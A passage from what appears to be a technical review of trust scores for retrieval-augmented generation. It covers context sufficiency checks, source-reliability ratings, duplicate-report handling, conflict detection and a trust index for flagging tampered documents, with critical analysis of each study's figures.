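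| CERTA-0 | An instruction to be honest about certainty | 124 (69%) |
| CERTA-1 | That instruction and the question–text similarity | 149 (83%) |
| CERTA-2 | All three similarities, calculated from a first answer, and their average | 142 (79%) |

Even with relevant text, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to only 12 of the 30 questions under CERTA-1, down from 22 under standard RAG. More "I don't know" answers aren't necessarily an improvement, although some of this caution is appropriate because many questions asked about personal preferences or morals. Only six questions were factual, and two of those had no definite answer, so the test can't show whether the scores help a model avoid factual errors.

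The average similarity also does not separate good text from bad very well. In one example, a relevant text about the meaning of life averaged 0.59. In another, a text about emotional intimacy averaged 0.47 for a question about government surveillance. The question–text similarity was only 0.19, but the other two values, 0.64 and 0.58, raised the average.

Telling a model that its certainty is about 0.5 may make it cautious whatever the retrieved text contains. Di Scala and colleagues didn't try random scores, which would have tested this. They also didn't test CERTA with users, so its effect on users' trust is unknown.

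### Text that is on topic but lacks the answer

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give the example of a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A search might return one passage that names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another about an award the film won in 2019. Both are on topic, and the second contains a year, but neither gives his birth date. Measuring each passage's similarity to the question can't show that the date is missing, because similarity mainly reflects whether the passage and the question are about the same things.

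The choice of test can hide this weakness. Chen, Hua and Xiao scored passages by the share of the question's words they contained. This simple score separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance), but its performance fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same passage. CERTA's irrelevant texts came from other questions, so they were a fairly easy test of relevance.

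A system needs to check whether the retrieved text is sufficient, which *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines as containing information that supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Like groundedness, sufficiency doesn't require the text to be true, but a system can judge sufficiency before an answer has been written.

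Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled. But sufficiency alone doesn't determine whether an answer is right. When the text was insufficient, the stronger models Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes by a lucky guess. Models also gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient.

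To predict errors, Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence with a judgment of whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. On HotpotQA, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% in the best cases, compared with using confidence alone. On another set of multi-step questions, it made no difference for that model.

Telling the model to decline when the text is insufficient is cheaper but unreliable. Chen, Hua and Xiao gave that instruction to 12 open-weight models, and they still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient text. Their own system, RINSE, scores the text before the model answers, typically in 36.5 milliseconds. It combines three checks:

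- whether the passages cover every part of the question
- whether any passage contains words that could be the answer
- whether a small language model's internal state, after it reads the passages together, resembles its state when the evidence is sufficient

Across six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient case higher than a matched insufficient one 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the text was sufficient, scored 78.4%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring method. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half correct.

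RINSE did less well at deciding which questions to pass on to the 12 models. With it, the models answered 51.1% of the questions whose retrieved text was insufficient, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the questions whose text was sufficient (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

A sufficiency check also has to use the same text that the model will read, since many systems shorten the search results to fit the prompt. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) looked at HotpotQA questions for which the search had found every necessary document. In 27% of cases, the shortened text no longer contained the reference answer, although a few of those texts still had it in other words. The average F1 was 0.61 when the shortened text contained the reference answer and 0.20 when it didn't. Bala's limit of 160 tokens was very tight. The bank system allows up to 2,000, but it also compresses the text,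 so a score based on the original passages could fail to reflect the loss of an answer during compression.

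## Weighting sources by their reliability

Suppose a user asks whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, and the retrieved pages wrongly say that it is. Singapore bans importing and selling gum, not chewing it. The pages still pass checks for relevance and sufficiency, and an answer that repeats their error is well grounded.

A trust score needs an estimate of the source's reliability to catch this kind of error. If a publisher's pages are right 60% of the time, an answer that faithfully repeats one of them has roughly a 60% chance of being right, however well the page supports it.

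Models don't reliably correct for bad sources on their own. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B both true and false texts, including Reddit posts with factual mistakes. The models relied too heavily on the texts, whether true or false. Having GPT-4o weigh the text against what it had learned in training raised its accuracy by up to 24.2 percentage points, but this can only help on subjects its training covered. Newer models may also be less likely to accept false texts.

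### RAVE's values for web domains

Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, give every web domain a credibility value from 0.4 to 1.0. Their top group includes Wikipedia, Reuters, the BBC and Nature. Government and university sites come next, then news outlets, .org sites and ordinary .com sites, with unclassified domains last. RAVE combines this value with relevance, the similarity between a search snippet and the claim in question:

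score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility

Suppose a very relevant page (0.90) is on a site with the lowest credibility, and a less relevant one (0.60) is on a site with the highest:

- Weak site: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70
- Strong site: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76

The less relevant page ranks first. A page on the weakest site needs a relevance 0.4 higher to tie with a page on the strongest site. If all the snippets have similar relevance, credibility determines the order.

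The values are rules of thumb, not measured error rates. Anyone can register a .org address. For news outlets, Li and Zubiaga list the words "news", "times", "post" and "journal", which suggests that the rule is based on whether the address contains one of them. If so, a fake newspaper could raise its value by putting one of these words in its address.

RAVE's task is claim detection, which means deciding whether a statement can be checked. "The Moon is made of cheese" can be checked, so its correct label is "verifiable" even though the statement is false. Good results on this task therefore wouldn't show that credibility values predict wrong answers, and the results were modest. The table shows how well GPT-4o did with different kinds of context.

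| Context given to GPT-4o | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: F1 | Political transcripts: accuracy | Political transcripts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.679 | 0.664 |
| Three random snippets | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Top three search results | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.699 | 0.691 |
| RAVE | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.695 |

The accuracies for the tweets are all consistent with a test set of 251 tweets. If that is the size, RAVE labelled 209 correctly, compared with 208 when using the search engine's own ranking. On the political transcripts, random snippets did almost as well as RAVE, so most of the improvement there came from adding any text at all.

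*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test of hand-set weights on 120 health documents. The share of relevant documents among the first five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But its measure of how often the search returned adversarial documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and the test didn't measure whether answers improved.

### ConflictScore

Retrieved pages may also contradict each other. Many tools that check answers against documents count a claim as supported if any one document supports it, which hides the disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to judge whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

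Suppose an answer makes two claims based on ten pages. Four pages support the first claim, one contradicts it and five are irrelevant. Five pages support the second claim and none contradict it. ConflictScore has two measures, and lower values are better on both. The first is the share of claims in conflict, here 1/2 = 0.5. The second is the share of contradicting pages among those that take a side, averaged over the claims, here (1/5 + 0/5) / 2 = 0.1. A page that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so an answer that mentions both sides can get a lower score.

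ConflictScore labels each document by its position on the claim, regardless of who published it. This suits its purpose of testing whether an answer acknowledges disagreement in its evidence. But it treats a conspiracy site contradicting a statistics office the same as two statistics offices contradicting each other. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting documents by reliability.

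A simple version was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with two possible answers each. With retrieved pages alone, gpt-oss-20b got 82.60% right. Its accuracy rose to 85.03% when it answered again after receiving the conflict labels, and to 85.19% when a model also assessed how trustworthy the documents were.

That last gain of 0.16 points amounts to about one question, since gpt-oss-20b presumably answered around 779 questions, the number that fits the results for two other models. A difference of one question is too small to distinguish a small benefit from none, or even from a small harm.

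Reliability ratings may still be useful despite this result, because the experiment didn't check whether the model's ratings of the documents were accurate, and it left little room for improvement. Liu and colleagues found conflicts in the evidence for 221 of gpt-oss-20b's answers. By their figures, about 21 of those were wrong after the model reconsidered them, and correcting all 21 would have added only about 2.7 points. A better test would use questions on which reliable and unreliable sources disagree.

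In the same experiment, a model first answered the gum question correctly, then changed its answer because several pages that it called authoritative said chewing gum was illegal. Giving more weight to sources that look authoritative would have made this error more likely.

### Expert ratings of publishers

RAVE's designers chose its values, but organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) have people assess news sites individually. NewsGuard's criteria include editorial standards, transparency and how a site handles corrections. MBFC considers a site's factual accuracy, political bias, traffic and age. The ratings therefore don't estimate how often a page is wrong. An accurate site could get a lower MBFC rating because it is new or strongly partisan.

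Researchers mostly use these ratings to judge other methods, which doesn't show how well the ratings themselves predict false pages. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) calls them "operational gold standards", but *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

Another problem is that raters don't cover every site. Of the 2,302 English-language news sites that Loru and colleagues took from NewsGuard's list, only 977 also had an MBFC rating. Chatbots also retrieve pages from shops, forums and companies, which news raters have little reason to cover.

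### Ratings by a language model

A language model can rate any site in seconds. Loru and colleagues gave three models the text of each site's homepage and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models correctly classified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They made more errors on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those unreliable. Their ratings also differed for sites with medium credibility on MBFC's scale, where GPT-4o mini labelled 75% unreliable and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

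All three models rated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than they did reliable centrist or left-leaning sites. A trust score that used these ratings would have the same bias, and users would see the lower score but not the reason for it.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) audited nine models and found that larger ones more often declined to rate a source. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that the models' ratings in that audit had a rank correlation of 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with experts' ratings. Asking a second model is therefore a weak check, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

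The models may also know little about smaller media markets. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam asked nine models about Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. Larger models often declined to answer because they lacked information, while smaller ones were more likely to make it up. All these audits used older models, so current ones may rate sources better.

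### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system can also estimate reliability without outside ratings by checking how often each source agrees with the others. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this with a set of test questions. A model answers each question several times, using documents from one source at a time. At first every source has one vote. The system then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

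1. For each question, choose the answer with the most votes.
2. Calculate w, the share of a source's answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring questions it can't answer. The source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.

The formula gives a weight of zero to a source that is right no more often than a random choice among N answers.

In one example, six sources were queried for the return date of season 8 of the television series *Shameless*. Three gave no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A simple vote picks 2018, but weighting the sources by reliability picks 2017. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89, so its weight was 4.34.

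Hwang and colleagues also measured answer accuracy with and without the weights, which few studies of source reliability do. They simulated nine sources, some right 90% of the time and others only 10%. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on questions people had typed into Google.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Standard RAG | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True reliabilities as weights |
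|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.686 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

When one of the nine sources was unreliable, the weights made no difference, since the other eight outvoted it anyway. With five unreliable sources, the weights added 11.5 percentage points. They helped even with seven, which seems surprising for a method based on agreement. This happened because each unreliable source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so these sources rarely agreed with each other, unlike the many real websites that repeat the same falsehood.

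The method gave encouraging results in a small test on real statements. Using Google News, it estimated that two politicians were right 17.5% and 53.9% of the time, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% according to fact-checkers. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the true figure 73.8%. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle on specialised topics, where there is little other material for comparison.

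### When the majority shares an error

Ranking sources by how much they agree can put them in the wrong order if many of them make the same mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows this with 13 AI agents as the sources. Six of them used the same weak model and were right on only 43% to 49% of the questions in one benchmark. Because they agreed with each other, a standard method for estimating reliability ranked them near the top. The correlation between the method's estimates and the agents' true accuracy was −0.62.

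Berti-Equille then reduced the weight of agents that agreed unusually often, so that each group of them counted as about one vote. The correlation rose to 0.94, and the combined answers were 71.6% accurate, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote. But the same correction usually lowered accuracy on this benchmark when the largest group was the most accurate. Neither of two statistics computed without labelled answers reliably distinguished these cases.

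Labelling a few questions worked better. Choosing the agent that was most accurate on 20 labelled questions beat every method of combining answers on three of four benchmarks. An operator with a few dozen sources could check 20 pages from each by hand. If 18 of a source's pages were right, its true accuracy would probably lie between about 70% and 97%. That is precise enough to identify a very poor source, but not to rank two good ones. Checking every publisher on the open web this way isn't practical.

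### Copies that look independent

News sites often publish the same story from one agency. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample left out many of the matching articles.

They also tested whether models treat copies of a report as further confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of these claims after reading one report and 71% after reading three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three, a difference that could be due to chance. When a note said that all three reports came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but the note barely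 affected the two smaller models.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that most of 13 open-weight models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals when sources disagreed. Showing the models a claim from the same social media account twice made them favour it over a government source's claim. Telling them to ignore repetition reduced the effect but often didn't remove it.

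Removing copies before the model reads them works better. Metales and colleagues tested this on real articles with inserted claims, keeping one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell from around 60% to 7%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 10 percentage points. Their text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited copies but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Comparing the people, places and organisations named in each article caught most of the reworded copies. This comparison can't detect outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

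Counting each source only once can go too far, however. Two articles may both rely on one agency and still add some evidence of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much related reports should count. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time, three reports agree, and the claim was as likely as not beforehand. Their formula then gives these probabilities:

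| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth this many independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without special instructions. Telling them to count each source once raised the root-mean-square error of their probabilities to about 0.21. The prompts stated how closely the reports were related, but a system searching the web would have to estimate this.

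### Good publishers with wrong pages, and new sites

A publisher's reliability is an average over its pages, so, like a model's benchmark score, it can't show which individual items are wrong. If 95% of a newspaper's pages are right, the other 5% get the same high value. The pages that a search returns also aren't a random sample, so a question about a popular myth may bring up the few pages on which a good publisher repeats it.

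New sites have no record to average. Eldifrawi and colleagues therefore rate a site from its articles without knowing its name. Language models check each article for false claims, propaganda, bias and misleading headlines, and recent articles count for more:

weight = 1 / (year of newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the latest year has a weight of 1, one from the year before 1/2, and one from two years before 1/3. On 300 sites, the factuality checks alone matched MBFC's five-level factuality rating 90% of the time without these weights and 95% with them. An earlier method that relied more on a model's prior knowledge of a site matched the rating 85% of the time, and most of its errors were on the 30 newest sites.

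These figures measure agreement with MBFC rather than with the truth. The fact-checking step also searches Google for evidence, so it can make the same mistakes as any system that relies on the accuracy of its search results.

### Publishers who adapt to the rating

Once a rating affects how many people see a site, its owner has a reason to raise the rating without improving the articles. The easiest way is to use the name of a more trusted source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the source is genuine. A page could gain credibility by claiming to quote a health ministry, for example. A system should therefore take the publisher's identity from the web address or its own records, not from the page's text.

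Ratings based on agreement can also be gamed by setting up several sites that publish the same claims in different words. Metales and colleagues' reworded articles show how easily rewording defeats simple text matching. User feedback can be faked too. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a source's score after each answer based on such feedback. The blockchain makes the recorded scores hard to alter, but it doesn't verify that the feedback was honest.

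A site can also earn a good rating honestly and then misuse it, or an attacker can take over its account. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be slow to detect this. Suppose 190 of a site's 200 pages from last year were right, giving it a reliability of 0.95. If the site then publishes ten false pages, its reliability falls only to 190/210, or 0.90. Giving last year's pages half the weight, as in Eldifrawi and colleagues' formula, lowers it to 95/110, or 0.86, which is still a high reliability value for the ten false pages.

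## Combining the signals into one number: the Tampere Trust Index

The documents behind an answer can support it and still contradict each other, or one of them can look tampered with. A program that accepts or rejects answers needs a rule for weighing these signals. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called the Trust Index, developed at Tampere University in Finland. It is meant to protect a RAG system against people who insert or alter documents in the collection the system searches.

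### Three signals and their weights

The index, T, runs from 0 to 1:

T = 0.40 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

- F is support. An entailment model compares the answer with each retrieved document.
- C is agreement, which measures how consistent the documents are with each other.
- P is suspicion of tampering. A detector checks each document for five kinds of warning sign, such as odd formatting or a second half that contradicts the first. Documents that match the question better count for more.

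The system can calculate C and P before the model writes anything, but it can calculate F only once the answer exists. An answer passes if T is at least 0.5. Giri and colleagues chose the weights by hand, giving F the most because they consider it the most precise signal, and P the least to limit false alarms.

F counts only support and ignores contradiction. The entailment model gives a contradiction probability of about 0.99 even to documents that are merely about something else, so counting contradictions would penalise harmless documents. If no document shows a meaningful sign of support, the system sets F to 0.5. This default is generous. If the model makes up an answer that no document supports, but the documents agree with each other (C = 1) and look clean (P = 0), the result is

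0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.80

With P at 0, such an answer would fail only if C fell below about 0.14. None of the three signals includes a rating of the publisher either, so pages that share an honest mistake can also produce a high T.

### What a weighted sum hides

Giri and colleagues point out a different problem. If F is 0.80, C is 0.70 and P is 0.90, then

T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59

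The answer passes even though the detector strongly suspects tampering. P can lower T by at most 0.25, so good values of F and C can make up for it. A weighted sum also gives the same result for situations that have little in common:

| Situation | F | C | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good support, but strong signs of tampering | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| No support found, and the documents agree poorly | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
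| Full support from some documents, but no agreement among them | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The right response is to remove a document in the first case, search again in the second, and tell the user that the sources conflict in the third. A user who sees only the score of 0.59 can't tell which case applies.

Giri and colleagues correct for the first case by multiplying T by an extra factor when P exceeds 0.70:

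d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

At a P of 0.90, d is 0.733, which lowers T from 0.59 to 0.43, so the answer fails. The correction is smaller when P is lower. With the same F and C, an answer with a P of 0.80 still passes, with a T of 0.53. If F and C are both 1, an answer passes until P reaches about 0.96. The correction doesn't affect the other two situations in the table.

### Results with altered documents

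The main test used questions from TruthfulQA, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers. Giri and colleagues ran 50 questions with the original documents, then ran the same 50 after altering 30% of the documents, for a total of 100 cases, 15 of them with an altered source document. The index was right in 91% of cases, compared with 85% for a program that trusted everything. It flagged 6 of the 15 altered cases (40%) and raised no false alarms.

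With only 15 altered cases, the true share caught could plausibly be between 20% and 64%. Five repeats all gave 40%, but they appear to have used the same questions and altered documents, so they show that rewriting the answers makes little difference. That is much weaker evidence than catching 40% of a new set of alterations would be.

In separate runs, the index caught all 15 cases of the most conspicuous type of alteration and none of the 15 in which a changed fact left the text looking normal. Giri and colleagues conclude that no change to the weights or threshold would catch the second type, because the system would need an outside source of facts.

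They also recalculated the main result with parts of the index removed. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

| Version | Altered cases caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 85) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| F and C | 2 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Weighted sum of all three | 2 | 0 | 23.5% |
| Weighted sum with the extra reduction | 6 | 0 | 57.1% |
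| P only | 8 | 2 | 64.0% |

The tampering detector caught more altered cases on its own than the full index did. Adding F and C removed the detector's two false alarms but also two of its correct detections. This may suit a system in which false alarms are especially harmful, but it is weak evidence for combining the signals.

Changing each weight by up to 0.10 left F1 between 54.5% and 57.1%. Giri and colleagues take this as a sign that their choice of weights is robust. It could equally mean that the weights matter little, since the extra reduction accounts for four of the six cases caught.

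A second test used 40 rules for writing secure software. With a mixture of alterations, the index caught only 1 of 12 altered cases, so it was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 85% for trusting every case.

### An altered document is not a wrong answer

All these results depend on error labels that Giri and colleagues assigned according to whether they had altered the document paired with the question. They did not check whether the answer was wrong, which is the label a trust score needs.

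The two can easily come apart. A model may ignore the altered document and answer correctly, but the test still expects the index to reject that answer. If a model misreads an unaltered document and gets the answer wrong, the test expects the index to accept it. The search may also fail to retrieve the altered document at all, in which case the index gets a missed detection for something it had no chance to examine. (Giri and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, which makes their detection rates look worse than they are.)

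Giri and colleagues introduced the label for cases in which the model ignores an altered passage and answers from the sound part of the text. Such an answer may well be right. The extra reduction in T, from 0.59 to 0.43, makes sense as a warning about the document collection, but it could make the index a worse guide to the answer itself.

So the 91% doesn't show how well the index identifies wrong answers, and the test doesn't show how often answers with a T of 0.59 are correct.

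### Hedged wording and different thresholds

The index works much less well with Qwen 3.5 35B, largely because of how that model writes. The entailment model scores the answer as worded, including any hedges. A document stating that chewing gum is legal in Singapore clearly supports an answer that says the same. It gives weaker support to "Based on the provided context, it appears that chewing gum is legal, though rules may vary," because it doesn't mention a provided context or varying rules. The probability of entailment therefore falls even though the main fact is correct. If F drops from 0.9 to 0.4, T drops by 0.20.

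Qwen's answers were long and hedged. In cases with unaltered documents, its average T was about 0.64, compared with 0.83 for Llama. C and P depend only on the documents, so if both models received the same ones, Qwen's F must have been about 0.48 lower on average (0.19 / 0.40). On Qwen's answers, the index raised 21 to 23 false alarms in 85 unaltered cases and was right only 71% of the time, while trusting every answer would have been right 85% of the time. The index was right 87% of the time on answers from Mistral 7B, which is one fifth the size of Qwen, so size doesn't explain the difference.

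This is a problem for a trust score, because a hedge may reflect real doubt. Replacing the entailment model with a language model judge might not help. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that such judges are biased against hedged answers, while human judges' accuracy barely changed (87.3% with plain wording and 87.0% with hedging). Removing stock phrases before the check might work better.

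Giri and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each model so that about a tenth of the cases with unaltered documents would fall below it. They then tested the thresholds on other cases.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.50 | Altered cases caught at 0.50 | Own threshold | Accuracy at own threshold | Altered cases caught at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 84.1% | 40.8% | 0.71 | 83.0% | 57.5% |
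| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 0.58 | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.73 | 65.5% | 53.3% | 0.43 | 74.5% | 40.0% |

An answer with a T of 0.60 would therefore pass if it came from Mistral or Qwen and fail if it came from Llama. A company that switches models without changing the threshold could get many more false alarms or far fewer warnings.

*Trustworthy RAG* calls the new thresholds optimal, but accuracy fell for two of the three models. The figures imply that about 26% of the cases in this test were altered, so trusting every case would have been right about 74% of the time. Mistral and Qwen only match that accuracy with their own thresholds. The AUROCs are more encouraging, because they show that the index ranks unaltered cases above altered ones more often than not for all three models. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed alteration is compared with a false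 alarm, which a rule based only on unaltered cases can't take into account.

### Other data and running time

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) warns that a threshold chosen on one labelled dataset may not perform the same on another. The Tampere index had this problem on FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking, where it was right 73% of the time, 12 points less often than if it had trusted every answer.

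Giri and colleagues recommend recalibrating for each dataset, but a new threshold could do little for FEVER, where the average T was only 0.035 higher for unaltered cases than for altered ones and the two groups overlapped. The gap on TruthfulQA was 0.225. Giri and colleagues had already lengthened the FEVER documents because about 70% of the F values for the original short claims were the default of 0.5.

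The index also took 14.7 seconds per answer, mostly because the entailment model ran up to 20 times on an ordinary processor. That is too slow for most live chats. Giri and colleagues expect a graphics processor to bring the time below 2 seconds, though they didn't measure this. Retrieving three documents instead of five roughly halved the computation needed for the entailment checks and gave the same detection results.

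### Learning the weights

Developers who set weights by hand can choose very different values. The Tampere index gives support from the documents a weight of 0.40, while Kamthan gave the similarity between answer and passages only 0.05 in AB-RAG. The bank search score also uses fixed weights.

Another option is to base the weights on how much each signal varies. *FIDES* (2026), a method for handling conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory, weights each signal by the inverse of its standard deviation, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. After rounding, its three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This prevents a signal from dominating just because its values are more spread out, and it needs no labelled answers. But a signal's spread doesn't show whether it predicts errors.

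To learn how much each signal should count, the developer needs answers that someone has judged right or wrong. A common method is logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a fitted weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. *SupportChain* (2026) does this with 16 signals from a RAG system, including search scores and whether the quoted evidence appears in the source. It is trained to predict whether the answer sufficiently matches the reference answer, which is much closer to what a trust score should predict than whether someone altered a document. It needs only 100 training questions.

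Fitted weights don't automatically stop one signal from making up for another, because logistic regression still adds the signals together. Decision-tree methods can learn a rule such as "if P is high, ignore F", provided the training data contain enough examples.

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) combines several automatic measures, with separate weights for each of four tasks. People rated answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 5, with about 100 judgments for each task, and a tree-based model combined the measures to match those ratings. The table gives two of the learned weights and the correlation with human ratings.

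| Task | Weight of language-model judges | Weight of word overlap | Best single measure | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The gain for long answers is substantial, but the gains for short answers and summaries are too small to mean much with so few judgments. The weights are hard to interpret. Measures that compare diagrams of each text's meaning got the largest share of the weight in three of the four tasks, although they correlated only weakly with human ratings on their own. They also outnumbered every other type of measure, which may have raised their total. Most of the measures need a reference answer, so a live system couldn't use this combination.

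### Learned scores that work without a reference answer

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, built a score that needs no reference answer once trained. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, marked school students' science answers as correct or incorrect. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combined five signals:

- the model's stated confidence
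- the probability it gave to its chosen mark
- agreement among repeated attempts
- the length of the student's answer
- how much human marks varied among similar answers

Cong and colleagues trained the forest on 10% of 4,562 human-marked answers and tested it on the rest. A final calibration step turned the forest's output into the probability that the student's answer was correct, so a value near 0 or 1 indicates a confident mark.

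The model's marks were right 70.4% of the time. When the system set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest trust scores, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. For every 100 answers, a teacher would mark 40 by hand and about 6 of the other 60 would get the wrong mark, compared with about 30 wrong marks if the model marked all 100.

The Brier score fell from 0.186 for the best single signal to 0.138 for the combination. Most of that gain came from the variation in human marks: without this signal, the score was 0.172. The signal suits a school test, where many students give similar answers, but a chatbot that receives a new question each time has no comparable set of marks. Agreement alone had the lowest ECE, at 0.029 compared with 0.044 for the full combination. However, agreement's worst error in any one bin was much larger, at 0.279 compared with 0.100.

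The broadest test of learned combinations, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), supports them more clearly. It compared four ways of combining signals, using four models and nine datasets without retrieval. One was the weighted average from *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), which was tuned on graded answers and usually beat its individual parts in that earlier paper. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings. Gains were often around 0.02, but reached 0.04 to 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. The ECE of the best combination never exceeded 0.06.

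About 100 labelled answers were enough to achieve some of this gain, and logistic regression usually levelled off after a few hundred at most. When Chauhan and colleagues trained a combination on one dataset and used it on another in the same field, AUROC fell by no more than 0.03.

They did not test whether weights learned on one model work for another, and their results give reason to doubt it. On a set of short factual questions, the best signal based on the token probabilities of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score with weights fitted to GPT-4o could therefore depend heavily on a signal that is almost useless for Gemini.

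### A case where learned weights did worse

Labelled data don't guarantee better weights. Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, scored a model's video-based estimates of quantities such as speed and acceleration. They combined eight signals, including whether the estimate changed when they altered a number in the accompanying text. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first column is the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The second is the average accuracy, from 0 to 1, of the highest-scoring half of the estimates.

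| Score | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Accuracy of the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers only | 0.534 | 0.499 |
| Eight signals, hand-set weights | 0.530 | 0.489 |
| Eight signals, equal weights | 0.566 | 0.444 |
| Eight signals, learned weights | 0.598 | 0.412 |

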